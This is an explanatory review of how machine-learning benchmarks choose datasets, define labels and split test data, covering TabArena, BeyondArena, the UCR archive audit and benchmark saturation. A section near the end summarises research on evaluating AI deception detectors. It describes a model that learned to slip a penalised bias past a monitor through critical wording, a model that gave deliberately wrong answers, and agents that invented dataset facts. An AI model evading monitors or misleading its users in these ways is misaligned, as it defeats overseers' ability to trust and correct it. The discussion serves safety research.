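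The limits also depend on what the suite is for. The AutoML benchmark, another suite on OpenML, tests software that builds models automatically. It drops the upper limits on rows and features and the rule on class balance, because such software should handle large or imbalanced data. It is stricter about image problems, limiting their number on the grounds that deep learning usually solves them better. Before that, the closest thing to a standard for such software was a set of 21 problems, a third of them image classification.

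### TabArena's ten criteria

Erickson and colleagues started TabArena from the datasets in 13 earlier benchmarks. Together, these benchmarks had 1,619 entries, including 450 from PMLB, a large collection of datasets for comparing algorithms, and 300 from TALENT, a broad suite for tabular models. Removing repeats left 1,053 distinct names. A program could match names and count rows, but two of the researchers investigated everything else by hand, often by finding and reading the paper that introduced the data.

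Four of the ten criteria concern what the data represent:

- The data must have started out as a table, and not as images, text, sound or a time series to be forecast.
- They must come from a real process, which excludes formulas and simulations.
- Somebody must have published them for a prediction task in a real application. This excludes surveys and tables meant for scientific discovery, unless later researchers used them for a real prediction problem.
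- A random split must suit the original task.

Three more criteria concern the particular copy of the data. The task must not repeat another one in the benchmark, the training set must have between 500 and 250,000 rows, and a version without harmful preprocessing must exist. Compressing the columns with a method computed on the whole dataset is harmful, for example, because it puts information about the test rows into the training rows, and no later split can remove it.

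The last three criteria decide whether the benchmark can use the data at all. The licence must allow scientific use, a program must be able to download the data from a public source, and the task must not raise obvious ethical concerns. Erickson and colleagues excluded Boston Housing on ethical grounds. One of its features comes from the share of Black residents in each neighbourhood. Bischl and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier suite, OpenML-CC18, includes some datasets with possible ethical problems, but they expect no harm as long as people use it only to compare algorithms.

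### From 1,053 datasets to 51

The largest exclusion that Erickson and colleagues explain was of 254 alternative versions of other datasets, almost a quarter of the pool. Of these, 118 were Feynman equations, which are physics formulas with rows of generated values. Another 62 were Friedman functions, artificial formulas that statisticians use to test regression methods, with different settings for each version. Most of the 254 came from PMLB. An average over such a collection largely measures how well models recover formulas.

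Other duplicates were harder to spot because competition organisers had hidden what the data were about. Many of these competition datasets were cut-down versions of known datasets under meaningless names, and benchmark builders had included them without noticing the duplication. In other cases, one name covered several different datasets. Some studies had dropped features, reduced the label to two classes or even predicted a different column. OpenML's version numbers added to the confusion, because a higher number means only that somebody uploaded another file under the same name. Erickson and colleagues conclude that comparing scores on one dataset across benchmarks was often invalid. For their own benchmark, they looked for the raw data behind each dataset.

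Many of the remaining losses reflect the age of the collections. At least 16 datasets were images of handwritten digits or letters, which Erickson and colleagues trace to a time before image models worked well. Many others were too small, and of the 142 of these that they could date, only four appeared after 2010. Many of these small datasets seem to have come from textbooks and tutorials. Most of the datasets excluded for their licence came from Kaggle, a site that hosts data competitions, and would otherwise have suited the benchmark well.

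Erickson and colleagues had 119 datasets left after all their other checks. They then rejected 68 of these, more than half, because a random split was wrong for the task, which left 51. Earlier benchmarks had routinely split such datasets at random.

The number of survivors from each earlier suite gives a rough idea of how far the criteria differ:

| Earlier suite | Datasets | Met TabArena's criteria |
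|---|---|---|
| TALENT | 300 | 39 |
| AutoML benchmark | 104 | 15 |
| OpenML-CC18 | 72 | 9 |
| TabReD | 8 | 0 |

About one dataset in seven or eight survived from each of the three larger suites. Erickson and colleagues class the AutoML benchmark as manually curated and TALENT as not, yet almost the same share of each survived. Manual curation therefore made little difference by itself, and the result depended on which criteria the curator used.

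A source can have few datasets accepted for reasons other than quality. TabReD consists of eight hand-picked datasets whose tasks change over time and therefore need a split by time. The first version of TabArena covers only tasks that suit a random split, so all eight were out of scope. Erickson and colleagues even cite the work behind TabReD to support their criticism of random splits. Of the 261 TALENT datasets that did not pass, some are formulas or copies, but others may be sound datasets with a restrictive licence or a time order.

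### What changes when the criteria change

BeyondArena tests this directly, because five of TabArena's seven authors worked on it and revised their own criteria. As *Beyond IID* explains, they wanted to know how tabular foundation models do on the harder kinds of data that earlier benchmarks had left out. They therefore had to let in much of what they had previously rejected:

| Kind of data | TabArena | BeyondArena |
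|---|---|---|
| Tasks that need a split by time or by group | Excluded | Included |
| Fewer than 500 training rows | Excluded | Included from 100 rows |
| More than 250,000 training rows | Excluded | Included, with at most 1 million rows used for training |
| Images, text or sound turned into a table | Excluded as a class | Allowed if tabular models can compete with specialised ones |
| Simulated data | Excluded | Allowed in principle, but none included |

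The change on converted data, meaning tables made from sources such as images or audio, demands the most of the curators. In TabArena, Erickson and colleagues excluded all such tables because they could not judge whether a tabular model was still a sensible choice without experts from each field. For BeyondArena, the curators consulted recent benchmarks for each application, or the paper that introduced the dataset, and checked that specialised models were not clearly better. A table made from ImageNet photographs easily fails this test. A table of measurements taken from sound recordings might pass if specialists still use such measurements. The curators concede that they are not experts in these fields but consider themselves able to read the literature well enough.

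TabArena excluded the Higgs dataset, a large set of simulated particle collisions, for consistency, although physicists had created it as a machine learning problem. The BeyondArena curators changed their minds about such simulations and now regard them as real random processes with important uses. They still left them out because particle physicists have their own benchmarks. For the same reason, they excluded tasks that TabArena's criteria had not singled out, such as predicting clicks on advertisements and ranking items for recommender systems.

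BeyondArena kept 142 of 1,128 candidates, or 12.6%, compared with 4.8% for TabArena. Its looser criteria explain only part of the rise, because the pools also differed. BeyondArena's pool included 304 datasets from the TabArena effort. These were all 51 that TabArena had accepted, plus those it had rejected because of their size, their split or other problems with the data. The pool left out the 180 Feynman and Friedman variants that TabArena had considered. BeyondArena also searched public repositories, government websites and seven benchmarks, including TabReD, that cover text or data that change over time or between groups.

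Even with this better pool, most of the rejected candidates were duplicates, did not represent a real application or had never been meant for prediction. Duplicates were a particular problem on Kaggle, where users earn medals and upvotes for new datasets and so have a reason to hide copying. The curators found that the only reliable way to identify a copy was to trace each dataset to its original source. When they could not, they compared its statistics with those of well-known datasets from the same field, and if the source was still unclear, they used their judgement.

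### Why other curators leave out images

Two more tabular benchmarks from 2026 also exclude data made from images, and their purposes give them more specific reasons than TabArena's.

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) tests feature selection, which means choosing a small set of columns that still allows good predictions. Its examples are a doctor who cannot order every diagnostic test and a climate scientist who wants a short list of factors behind extreme weather. In such cases each column costs money or has a meaning of its own. Schäfer and colleagues object that earlier studies relied on text, images and synthetic data that do not represent this practical problem. A camera, for example, records all the pixels of a photograph at once, so choosing 100 of them saves no measurements, and a list of 100 pixel positions explains little.

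They collected 368 candidates from 73 articles and kept 71, using criteria close to TabArena's. They also required at least ten features, since there is little to select from a handful of columns. When they applied their data quality standards to 20 earlier feature-selection benchmarks, ten had no dataset that passed. All 11 datasets in a 2013 study were synthetic and failed, while all six in a 2008 biomedical study passed.

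*INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a large language model can use its general knowledge to correct for a misleading training sample. It starts with an ordinary dataset and fits a simple linear model to measure how strongly each feature is related to the label. It then selects training rows so that one of these relationships looks up to five times stronger than it is, much weaker, or reversed. The test rows still come from the full population. For example, a language model that knows smoking harms the lungs might not be misled by a sample in which smokers seem healthier.

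The experiment only makes sense if the columns have meaningful names, because neither people nor models have prior knowledge about the effect of an image's 412th pixel. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues therefore exclude image and sound data from INCONVENIENT, a broad suite of 200 datasets from OpenML, Kaggle and TALENT. Meaningful column names are its one strict criterion. This ensures that a model could in principle use its knowledge, but it does nothing about copies or unsuitable splits. Only 39 of the 300 datasets in TALENT, one of the suite's sources, met TabArena's criteria.

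The same photographs could therefore be acceptable in another benchmark. Long Range Arena required long sequences, whether or not individual pixels had meaning. A general ban on images is a shortcut that saves curators from judging each case.

### Screening by machine, decision by people

All these curators chose from existing datasets, many of which were already in several benchmarks. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead built TIME, a benchmark for foundation models that forecast time series, from data that other benchmarks had rarely or never used. These models learn from huge collections of series that probably include the older public datasets, so a good score on an old dataset might come from having seen it in training. The team gathered data from government websites, partners in industry and universities, open repositories and forecasting competitions. TIME has 50 datasets and 98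 forecasting tasks.

In the first round of selection, people checked that each series had valid, regular timestamps and came from a process that someone could reasonably forecast. They dropped series that were too short, removed variables irrelevant to the application, and looked at plots to find series that were constant or full of gaps. If the quality was poor over the full period, they looked for a shorter usable stretch.

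A program then examined what remained in five steps:

1. It filled in missing timestamps and moved misaligned ones to the nearest regular time.
2. It flagged series with too many missing values, too few observations or almost no variation. A series counted as nearly constant if, for example, its five most common values made up most of the observations.
3. It applied the Ljung-Box test, which checks whether a series is correlated with its own past. A series without such correlation looks like pure noise and offers a model nothing to forecast from.
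4. It replaced extreme values with the last valid one.
5. It flagged pairs of variables that were so strongly correlated that one might be redundant.

The fourth step has to distinguish errors from real spikes. The program treats a value as an error if it lies more than nine interquartile ranges from the median of a window of neighbouring values. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values. If the median is 100 and the middle half runs from 95 to 105, only values below 10 or above 190 count as errors. The limit is deliberately wide so that the program keeps sudden rises in demand while removing broken sensor readings.

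Apart from these repairs, the program wrote its findings into a summary for each dataset, and people decided what to do about them. The correlation check, for example, can't determine which columns to remove. The numbers of free spaces in different car parks rise and fall together, and Qiao and colleagues consider it right to remove the redundant ones. Economic indicators such as output and employment also move together, but forecasters have to deal with that connection, so the indicators belong in the data. The correlations could be identical in both cases, so the decision requires someone who knows what the columns mean.

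OpenML-CC18 excluded any dataset that failed a numerical limit, whereas in TIME a variable that fails a check is examined more closely. The closer look takes more work, but a rigid threshold would probably have removed the economic data or kept the car park data.

Qiao and colleagues also set the forecast horizon, or how far ahead the model has to predict, according to how people would use the forecast. Many older benchmarks ask for a fixed number of steps, such as 720, whatever the data. That is 30 days for hourly data but 60 years for monthly data. In TIME, series with frequent measurements get a short, a medium and a long horizon, while those with infrequent measurements or little data get a single horizon that makes sense in practice. The test period covers complete seasonal cycles. The researchers based these choices on knowledge of each field and on suggestions from a language model.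 Two curators with the same data but different users in mind could reasonably choose different horizons.

### Is curation just the curators' opinion?

A ranking on a curated benchmark could reflect its curators' taste, since other people might have chosen differently. The concern is greater when curators also build models. *Beyond IID* discloses that the person who led BeyondArena's dataset curation is also a developer of TabPFN-2.6, one of the models the benchmark tests.

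The record gives the objection some support. Largely the same group excluded simulated data from TabArena and accepted them in principle a year later. Bischl and colleagues inspected OpenML-CC18 by hand for months, yet Erickson and colleagues list it among the benchmarks without manual curation. The reasons given for exclusion also depend partly on the order of work, because Erickson and colleagues stopped examining a dataset as soon as it clearly failed one criterion. Their published counts therefore include only the first reason somebody noticed. For example, they counted the Feynman equations as alternative versions, though these would also have failed as generated data. The counts can't be used to work out how many datasets would return if, say, the licence criterion were dropped.

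BeyondArena had more reviewers. At least one of four curators reviewed each selected dataset, two or more reviewed 51% of them, and the team discussed contested cases. Only one person reviewed each of the remaining datasets, about 70 of the 142. The 51% figure also covers only accepted datasets. Strange model results can later expose a wrongly accepted dataset, but nobody runs models on the rejected ones. A second review is also not necessarily independent of the first. Measuring how subjective the criteria are would require two curators to judge the same datasets separately, then counting how often they agree.

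Automatic rules still depend on judgement. Somebody chose 500 rows as the lower limit for OpenML-CC18, and somebody decided that in doubtful cases a simulation counts as artificial. A program has the advantage of applying such choices consistently, but it can only use recorded information. Repositories rarely record whether a random split suits the task or whether the labels came from a formula. Erickson and colleagues argue that automatic selection is more biased than careful reading because it lets in datasets that the missing information would have excluded. The mistakes in OpenML-CC18 fit this argument. Everyone involved agrees that *balance_scale* is artificial, for example, so its inclusion is not a matter of taste.

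BeyondArena's curators tried having AI agents do the reading, with limited success. When asked to work out missing facts about a dataset, the agents made some up and misjudged others. They were most useful for filling in standard forms from notes that people had written. This was one team's experience with the tools of early 2026, and better agents may invent less. But the curators blame the missing documentation more than the tools, and a stronger agent would still lack those facts wherever the original source no longer exists or never included them. Agents already help find candidates, as one did for MMBU.

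The curators answer the objection mainly by publishing their reasoning. Erickson and colleagues put their notes on each dataset online, including their observations and final decision, and invite others to dispute them. They also provide a checklist for proposing new datasets. BeyondArena adds a Python notebook for each included dataset, with the code that turns the original file into the final table and its splits. Readers who think simulated collisions belong in a tabular benchmark can add the Higgs data and rerun the comparison.

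Published notes let people settle a disagreement about a particular dataset by looking at its source, instead of arguing about taste, though they don't make the decision right. They are more helpful for accepted datasets than for rejected ones. TabArena's curators stopped checking a dataset at the first criterion it failed, so a reader who shows that they were wrong about that criterion still has to check the other nine.

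## Do the labels and test splits ask the question the benchmark claims?

A label can be wrong in two ways. Its value can be wrong, as when an answer key gives 36 for a sum that comes to 37. Its definition can also be wrong, and proofreading won't catch this, because each label correctly records something other than what the benchmark is supposed to test. For example, a heartbeat dataset meant to test whether a model can recognise heart disease might have labels that record which patient each heartbeat came from.

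An expert can often find a wrong label value by working through the question again, but finding a wrong label definition requires knowing why the data exist and who labelled them, and a data file rarely records either. The test split is also part of the question because it determines what counts as a new case.

### Errors in the answer key

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong labels in seven language-model benchmarks totaling 20,986 questions. Three contain multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. In the other four, a model picks the best of two or more answers to the same prompt. Developers use these four to assess reward models, which score answers so that a language model can learn from the scores.

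The researchers had 114 models answer the questions and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. For each question, they compared two curves, one in which the most able models almost always match the answer key and one in which they almost never do. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

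They flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those they could analyse. To check the flags, they gave GPT-5.4 the arguments that strong models had made for and against each answer key and asked for a verdict. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding matters of taste, 95% had a wrong key. One flagged question is about business etiquette in Japan, and the answer marked correct says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

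The rate of flags was below 1% in the two mathematics benchmarks but 32% in the hard chat questions of RM-Bench. Its builders had paired a short, correct answer with a long, detailed one containing planted errors, and always marked the short one as better. Sometimes the planted errors mattered less than what the short answer left out. Other wrong answer keys came from older datasets whose mistakes the builders had copied without checking, and some questions had no single best answer.

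A flag is a reason to review a question, but it doesn't prove that the key is wrong. Six flagged questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers independent experts had confirmed. On these, weak models seem to guess while stronger ones agree on the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a faulty key. The method also misses some bad questions, around 500 or 3% of the unflagged ones. GPT-5.4 was itself one of the 114 models, and removing it from the panel left the ranking of suspicious questions almost unchanged, but strong models may share mistakes that this check would not reveal.

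Ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key gives much of the benefit of the full statistical method. Of the top 200 questions in that ranking, 91.5% had wrong keys, compared with 95% for the full method.

Agreement with wrong keys can also be a sign that a model has overfit a benchmark. On questions with a suspect key, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model that ranks high on one of these benchmarks, agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data, which included 40 million pairs of answers drawn from public datasets, may have contained the benchmark's questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public.

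Methods of this kind can't find a wrong definition, because they rely on strong models' predictions differing from the answer key. If the labels consistently follow the wrong definition, a model trained on them will learn to reproduce them, and a better model will match the key more closely.

### Right answers to a different question

The audit of the UCR archive by Swelam and colleagues looked for wrong definitions. They followed each of the 128 datasets through three stages, recording two facts about each:

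1. **The source study.** Which publication did the data come from, and did it pose a prediction task that somebody outside the study needed?
2. **The labelled task.** Do the positions along a series represent time, some other order or the steps of a simulation, and how does the archive's label relate to the original task?
3. **The split.** Who divided the data into training and test sets, and is the test set independent of the training set?

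The auditors tagged each entry in their published record with the kind of evidence behind it, such as a passage from a source, a calculation on the archive's files, or their own inference. They entered "unknown" where the sources gave no answer.

AI agents did most of the reading. One agent drafted each record and had to quote a supporting sentence for every decisive claim. A second agent read the sources before seeing the draft, then checked the quotations. Two more agents worked out the verdicts again from the finished records, and the researchers decided the cases where the agents disagreed or were unsure. Requiring quotations guards against made-up facts about datasets, a problem BeyondArena's curators had found with agents. The process is less likely to catch a misreading that all the agents share, because people looked hardest at the disputed cases.

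Swelam and colleagues found that 52 of the 128 datasets have no real prediction problem behind their labels. Of the other 76, only 38 contain measurements taken over time, and the rest are spectra, outlines and other ordered data. The 76 include four datasets with poorly documented origins, which the auditors counted despite their doubts. Even a real temporal task may not require a model to use the order of the measurements, and the shuffling experiments tested whether it does.

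The artificial labels arose in four ways:

| Origin of the label | Datasets | Example | What the source study asked | What the archive asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about the recording | 13 | *ItalyPowerDemand* | No prediction question; the data are records of electricity demand | Is this day in the cold or the warm half of the year? |
| The identity of the source | 14 | *CinCECGTorso* | How large is the damaged area of the heart, and where is it? | Which of four people is this? |
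| A replacement for the original task | 13 | *AllGestureWiimoteX* | Who is holding the game controller? | Which of ten gestures is this? |
| A staged or simulated demonstration | 17 | *ShapeletSim* | No outside question; researchers built the simulator so that one family of methods would win | Which of two shapes is hidden in the noise? |

These counts add up to 57 because five datasets belong in two rows. For example, the archive's curators staged the recordings in *GunPointMaleVersusFemale*, and its labels identify which of the two actors is moving, so Swelam and colleagues list it as both a staged demonstration and an identity task. Their summary chart places each dataset in only one column. It puts all five overlapping datasets in the columns for recording facts or identity, so it shows 12 staged or simulated datasets instead of the 17 in the full lists.

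The case that gave the audit its title began with an experiment to find out whether vital signs reveal internal bleeding before it becomes critical. Researchers recorded airway pressure, arterial blood pressure and central venous pressure in 52 pigs before and after deliberately injuring them. The recordings reached the archive through Guillame-Bert and Dubrawski (2017), *Classification of Time Sequences using Graphs of Temporal Constraints*, who were developing algorithms for classifying sequences.

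Dau and colleagues describe how the archive's curators made one dataset from each vital sign. Each pig became a class, so there are 52 possible answers and a random guess is right about 2% of the time. The training set has two series per pig, the first 2,000 measurements from before the injury and the first 2,000 from after it. The test set has four series per pig, the next two stretches of 2,000 measurements from each of the same two recordings.

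Each label names the pig that a trace came from, so a healthy trace and a bleeding trace from the same pig have the same label. The labels are correct, but to score well, a model has to ignore the change that the experiment was meant to detect. The curators said the datasets interested them because the series are not aligned with one another, there are many classes with few examples each, and each class contains two quite different patterns. These are good reasons to challenge an algorithm with the data, but a hospital or a vet could not conclude anything about bleeding from the scores.

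The same recordings could be used to answer the original question. The curators would have had to label each series "before" or "after", and to keep all of a pig's series in either the training set or the test set, because a useful bleeding detector has to work on animals it wasn't trained on.

The 52 tasks are ones that nobody had needed, as far as the auditors could establish, but some could still turn out to be useful. Swelam and colleagues point out that a constructed label does not make a task invalid, and some of the 52 look more useful than the pig tasks. Gesture recognition is a practical problem, even though the study behind the controller data was about identifying users. In the *Worms* datasets, the task is to predict whether a worm is a normal or a mutant strain, which a biologist might well want to do, although the original study had only looked for recurring patterns of movement.

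### Does the test set contain new cases?

Even a well-chosen label can give a misleading score if the test cases are not really new. Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches a model through the training data or the way the data was split. Swelam and colleagues found leakage in 41 datasets and lacked the information to check another 65. They could confirm a proper separation for only seven. The remaining 15 were simulated data or records of a continuing process, such as daily traffic, in which training and test days may share a season or an event.

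In 17 of the 41, at least one test series is identical to a training series. These make up 37% of the test set in *PowerCons*, which holds electricity use, and 16% in *Crop*, which holds satellite measurements of fields. When the auditors removed the duplicates and ran the classifier MiniRocket again, its accuracy fell on several datasets. They also scored the repeated test series separately from the others:

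| Dataset | Repeated test series | Accuracy on repeated series | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PowerCons* | 67 of 180 | 100% | 99.1% |
| *Crop* | 2,753 of 16,800 | 99.2% | 72.2% |
| *Worms* | 10 of 77 | 100% | 70.1% |
| *ElectricDevices* | 208 of 7,711 | 36.5% | 75.2% |

Combining the two columns gives MiniRocket an overall accuracy of 76.6% on *Crop*, about four points higher than its accuracy on series it hasn't seen. The many duplicates in *PowerCons* hardly affect accuracy, because the classifier gets nearly everything right anyway. In *ElectricDevices*, duplicates lower overall accuracy because 54 groups of identical series have conflicting labels, so no classifier can get every copy right.

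The 41 datasets include six trivial cases, in which only one or two test series match a training series. One is *MixedShapesRegularTrain*, where a single match among 2,425 test series cannot noticeably change a score.

The other 24 datasets have no identical series, but their training and test sets share a source. *Wafer* contains readings from six sensors that monitored each wafer during the manufacture of computer chips. The archive treats the six traces from a wafer as separate examples and splits them without regard to the wafer, so every training example has another trace from the same wafer in the test set. *ECG200* contains 200 heartbeats from one long recording of one patient, so its test set cannot measure how a model would do on other patients, or on the same patient a month later.

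Whether it is a fault for training and test data to share a source depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* illustrates this with two fraud analysts, Alice and Bob. A random split makes Bob's model look better than it is, because he needs it to judge new payments. A split by time would instead understate the performance of Alice's model, which she will never use on payments from a later period. Her payments are not independent of one another, but this doesn't matter for her purpose, because she trains on and classifies payments from the same pool.

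A bank about to open in a new country would need another split, one that keeps all the payments from any one country on the same side, so that the model is tested on countries absent from its training data. *Beyond IID* calls this a grouped split. BeyondArena's curators also warn that choosing one split does not remove the other dependencies. A split by time can still leave the same customer on both sides.

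Two datasets in the UCR archive show the effect. Both use gestures that the same four people performed while wearing a smartwatch, in two sessions a few days apart. In *GesturePebbleZ1*, the training data come from the first session and the test data from the second, so all four people appear in both. In *GesturePebbleZ2*, the training data come from two people and the test data from the other two. *UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (Dau, Keogh and colleagues, 2018), the guide that comes with the archive, reports that a simple classifier, which gives each test series the label of the most similar training series, was wrong 27% of the time on the first version and 33% on the second.

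Swelam and colleagues count *GesturePebbleZ1* as leaking because they assume the model should work for new wearers. But a watch that learns its owner's gestures should be tested on known people recorded again on another day, as in this split. They accept that reasoning for another gesture dataset, *UWaveGestureLibrary*, whose original system was personalized to each user. Their count of leaking datasets therefore depends partly on guesses about the intended user, which they label as inferences. However, no plausible user would want the split in *Wafer*.

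The 65 datasets went unchecked mostly because records are missing. Ten of them contain outlines of finger bones traced from X-rays, with no record of which patient each outline came from. If outlines from one hand appear in both the training and test sets, a model could score well by recognising that hand. A column of patient numbers would let researchers check for this. The curators did prevent a similar overlap in *EthanolLevel*, a test for forged spirits, by keeping each type of bottle out of one of the two sets. If a researcher pools and reshuffles those data, a model could score well by recognising the bottle instead of the alcohol.

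### What the UCR curators say the archive is for

Dau and colleagues, who curate the archive, do not claim that it represents real problems. They write that they created it out of frustration with papers that reported results on one dataset and implied that the results would hold elsewhere. They concede that better accuracy on the archive is "at best a poor proxy" for solving real-world problems. They also call its format "very contrived" and say that getting real data into that format is often much harder than classifying it.

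In one of the archive's cricket datasets, for example, each series is one of 12 hand signals made by an umpire. The umpire makes no signal for perhaps 99% of a match, so Dau and colleagues accept the argument that a practical system would need a thirteenth class for everything else. That class would be large and varied, and might well be the hardest to recognise.

They also defend some of the choices that later critics disliked. They published a single fixed split so that anyone who reruns a deterministic method should get exactly the same number, and a different number points to a bug. They never intended the split to rule out more thorough testing. Eamonn Keogh, who co-founded the archive, regrets only that some researchers treat higher accuracy on it as enough to justify a paper.

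This reply answers the charge that the curators oversold the archive, and it is consistent with the auditors' view that the archive is reasonable for comparing algorithms. It does not support citing a high rank on the archive as evidence that a method is ready for clinical monitoring. It also does not show that the best algorithm for telling individual pigs apart would be the best for detecting bleeding. The audit does not settle that question either, because Swelam and colleagues did not recompute the ranking of classifiers without the 52 artificial tasks.

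### How to check a label's definition

The UCR audit suggests a set of questions that a curator can put to any dataset. Each question needs a particular record, and the archive has examples of what happens without it:

| Question | Record that answers it | UCR example |
|---|---|---|
| Why did somebody collect the data? | A publication or a statement from the collector | *Symbols* comes from a copying experiment with 13 participants and no publication |
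| Who would use the prediction? | A description of the application | *CBF* is an artificial signal made to demonstrate a method |
| Who assigned the labels, and what does each class mean? | The labelling procedure | *ChlorineConcentration* has three classes with no documented meaning |
| What else differs between the classes? | Dates, devices, places and people for each example | *GunPointOldVersusYoung* compares actors filmed 15 years apart, with different equipment |
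| What counts as a new case for the user? | An identifier for each patient, device or session, and a time where it matters | *Meat* comes from 60 samples measured twice, with no record of how they were split |
| Do any examples repeat, and do their labels agree? | The data files | *ElectricDevices* has identical series with different labels |
| What has changed since the first release? | A version history and a named maintainer | The 2015 release accidentally swapped the training and test sets of 14 datasets |

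A curator can answer only the sixth question from the data files alone. The fourth is the most likely to reveal a shortcut, and a curator can follow it up with an experiment, such as checking whether a model can tell the recording sessions apart when the people are the same.

BeyondArena stores many of these records in a standard machine-readable format. Each file lists the column to predict, the column that identifies groups or times, the train-test splits and any anomalies the curators noticed. Because the file identifies the group column, anyone can check that no group appears in both the training and test sets.

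Rieck (2026), in *Have Graph — Will Lift?*, argues that for many graph datasets nobody can reliably say who collected the data, for what purpose, or who is supposed to maintain them. Rieck searched the source code of PyTorch Geometric, a standard software package for graph learning, for the addresses from which it downloads data. Six pointed to Dropbox, five to Amazon's cloud storage and six to a website that no longer works. If a dataset disappears, researchers can't repeat earlier experiments on it and curators can't check its labels. Rieck asks for version control, a maintenance plan and datasheets, which are standard forms describing how and why somebody made a dataset.

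Good documentation does not guarantee a useful task. Rieck's own example, MANTRA, contains more than 43,000 surfaces assembled from triangles and over 250,000 of their three-dimensional counterparts. Its source is known, its labels follow from mathematics, and it has version numbers. One task is to recognise what kind of surface the triangles form, such as a sphere or a torus (the shape of a ring doughnut). But existing algorithms can already compute many of the answers, so by the UCR auditors' standards the task would probably count as a demonstration. Rieck presents the surface tasks as a basic test that any model said to learn shapes of this kind should pass perfectly, and reports that current models fall far short. The labels support this clear, limited claim.

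### Labels that depend on what a model believed

For the pigs, the source study shows what the right label would have been, but some labels in AI safety have no such source to check against. Safety researchers want to build deception detectors, which would raise an alarm when an AI system tries to mislead its users or developers, even if its behaviour looks innocent. To test a detector, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field does not yet have such examples.

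The three Google DeepMind researchers focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give somebody a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that is merely mistaken is not deceptive in this sense. The label "deceptive" is therefore a claim about the model's beliefs and aims, but an observer sees only its output.

One of their examples comes from MASK, a benchmark that measures how often models lie. The prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, where an incident has taken place that nobody else knows about. The president then asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which contradicts the prompt, so MASK's procedure would label the answer dishonest. But the answer also described the agent snapping to attention and keeping a calm face, so the model may have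 been writing a story rather than trying to deceive anyone.

To test whether models take such prompts seriously, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see the prompts in real use. Most of the models judged most parts of MASK much less plausible than a set of prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's writer. It often guessed a safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK, but rarely for the real prompts. This evidence is only suggestive, because asking about realism may itself prompt a suspicion that the model did not have when it first answered.

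A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that the model honestly says something false. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it kept saying so under questioning and was very hard to talk out of it. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. A dataset that labelled the first case as lying would arguably be wrong, since the model seems to have accepted the claim.

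A third example uses a multiple-choice question about viruses. The user says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon and demands a one-letter reply. The label "deceptive" may not fit a wrong answer here, even if the model would otherwise get the question right. Google's Gemma 3 often gave the wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to admit. Gemma may instead have been combining a refusal with the instruction to answer in one letter, although Smith and colleagues allow that it may have been attempting deception and not been capable enough to hide it.

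Even behaviour that misleads somebody can be a habit with no plan behind it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been concealing its reasons, or it might have acquired a reflex. To test this, Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation slightly, especially what the other party knows or believes, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This applies the fourth question in the table, what else could explain the same output, to motives.

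Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem by leaving intent aside and labelling lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false. Such examples are easier to produce, but the label still depends on what the model believes. Consistent answers to differently worded questions are usually good evidence of a belief, but not when the model is keeping up a lie, which is what the labels are meant to identify.

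Another approach is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The label is generally clear when the text states an intention to deceive. But a detector tested only on such cases might be picking up words about deceiving, and would then miss a model that deceives without writing about it. Today's models seem to need written reasoning for elaborate deception, so Smith and colleagues consider these labels sound for now.

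Labels from role-play may still be good enough. MASK's builders designed it to measure a model's overall tendency to lie, and its total score may be informative even if individual labels are doubtful. A detector that works on acted deception may also work on real deception. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility, but testing it would require examples of real strategic deception with labels that researchers trust.

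## When is a task too easy to tell models apart?

A dataset can have meaningful labels and a suitable split and still be useless for ranking models if they all do equally well on it. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. The 2021 paper that introduced the problems reported a best score of 6.9%. Five leading models from 2025 all scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a range of five problems, so the benchmark is almost no help in choosing among them.

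Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it is so easy that it doesn't separate the top models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point where the top models' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences, and are also near the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. When only the first condition holds, the paper uses the term stagnation. On LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, the five best models scored within 1.09 points of each other at about 79%, which left plenty of room for a better model to score higher.

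Saturation does not prove that models have mastered the task. Mastery means reliably doing what the benchmark was built to measure, and high scores are evidence of it only if the questions cover that ability and the answer key is right. A faulty key also hides mastery. If 5% of the keyed answers are wrong, models that answer every question correctly will all appear stuck at about 95%. Faulty scoring contributed to the plateau on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Matching human performance doesn't mean that a benchmark can no longer tell models apart, since two models can both outscore people and still differ clearly from each other.

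### What easy datasets do to a ranking

In a suite, the harm from an easy dataset depends on how the builders combine the results. Suppose two models both reach 99% on nine datasets, but one reaches 80% and the other 60% on the tenth. Their mean accuracies are 97.1% and 95.1%, so a 20-point difference on the only informative dataset shrinks to 2 points overall.

Elo gaps between models shrink similarly. Suppose model A beats model B on 30 of 40 hard datasets, which corresponds to a gap of about 190 points. If the suite also has 40 easy datasets on which they tie exactly, and each tie counts as half a win, A's share of wins falls from 75% to 62.5% and the gap shrinks to about 90 points.

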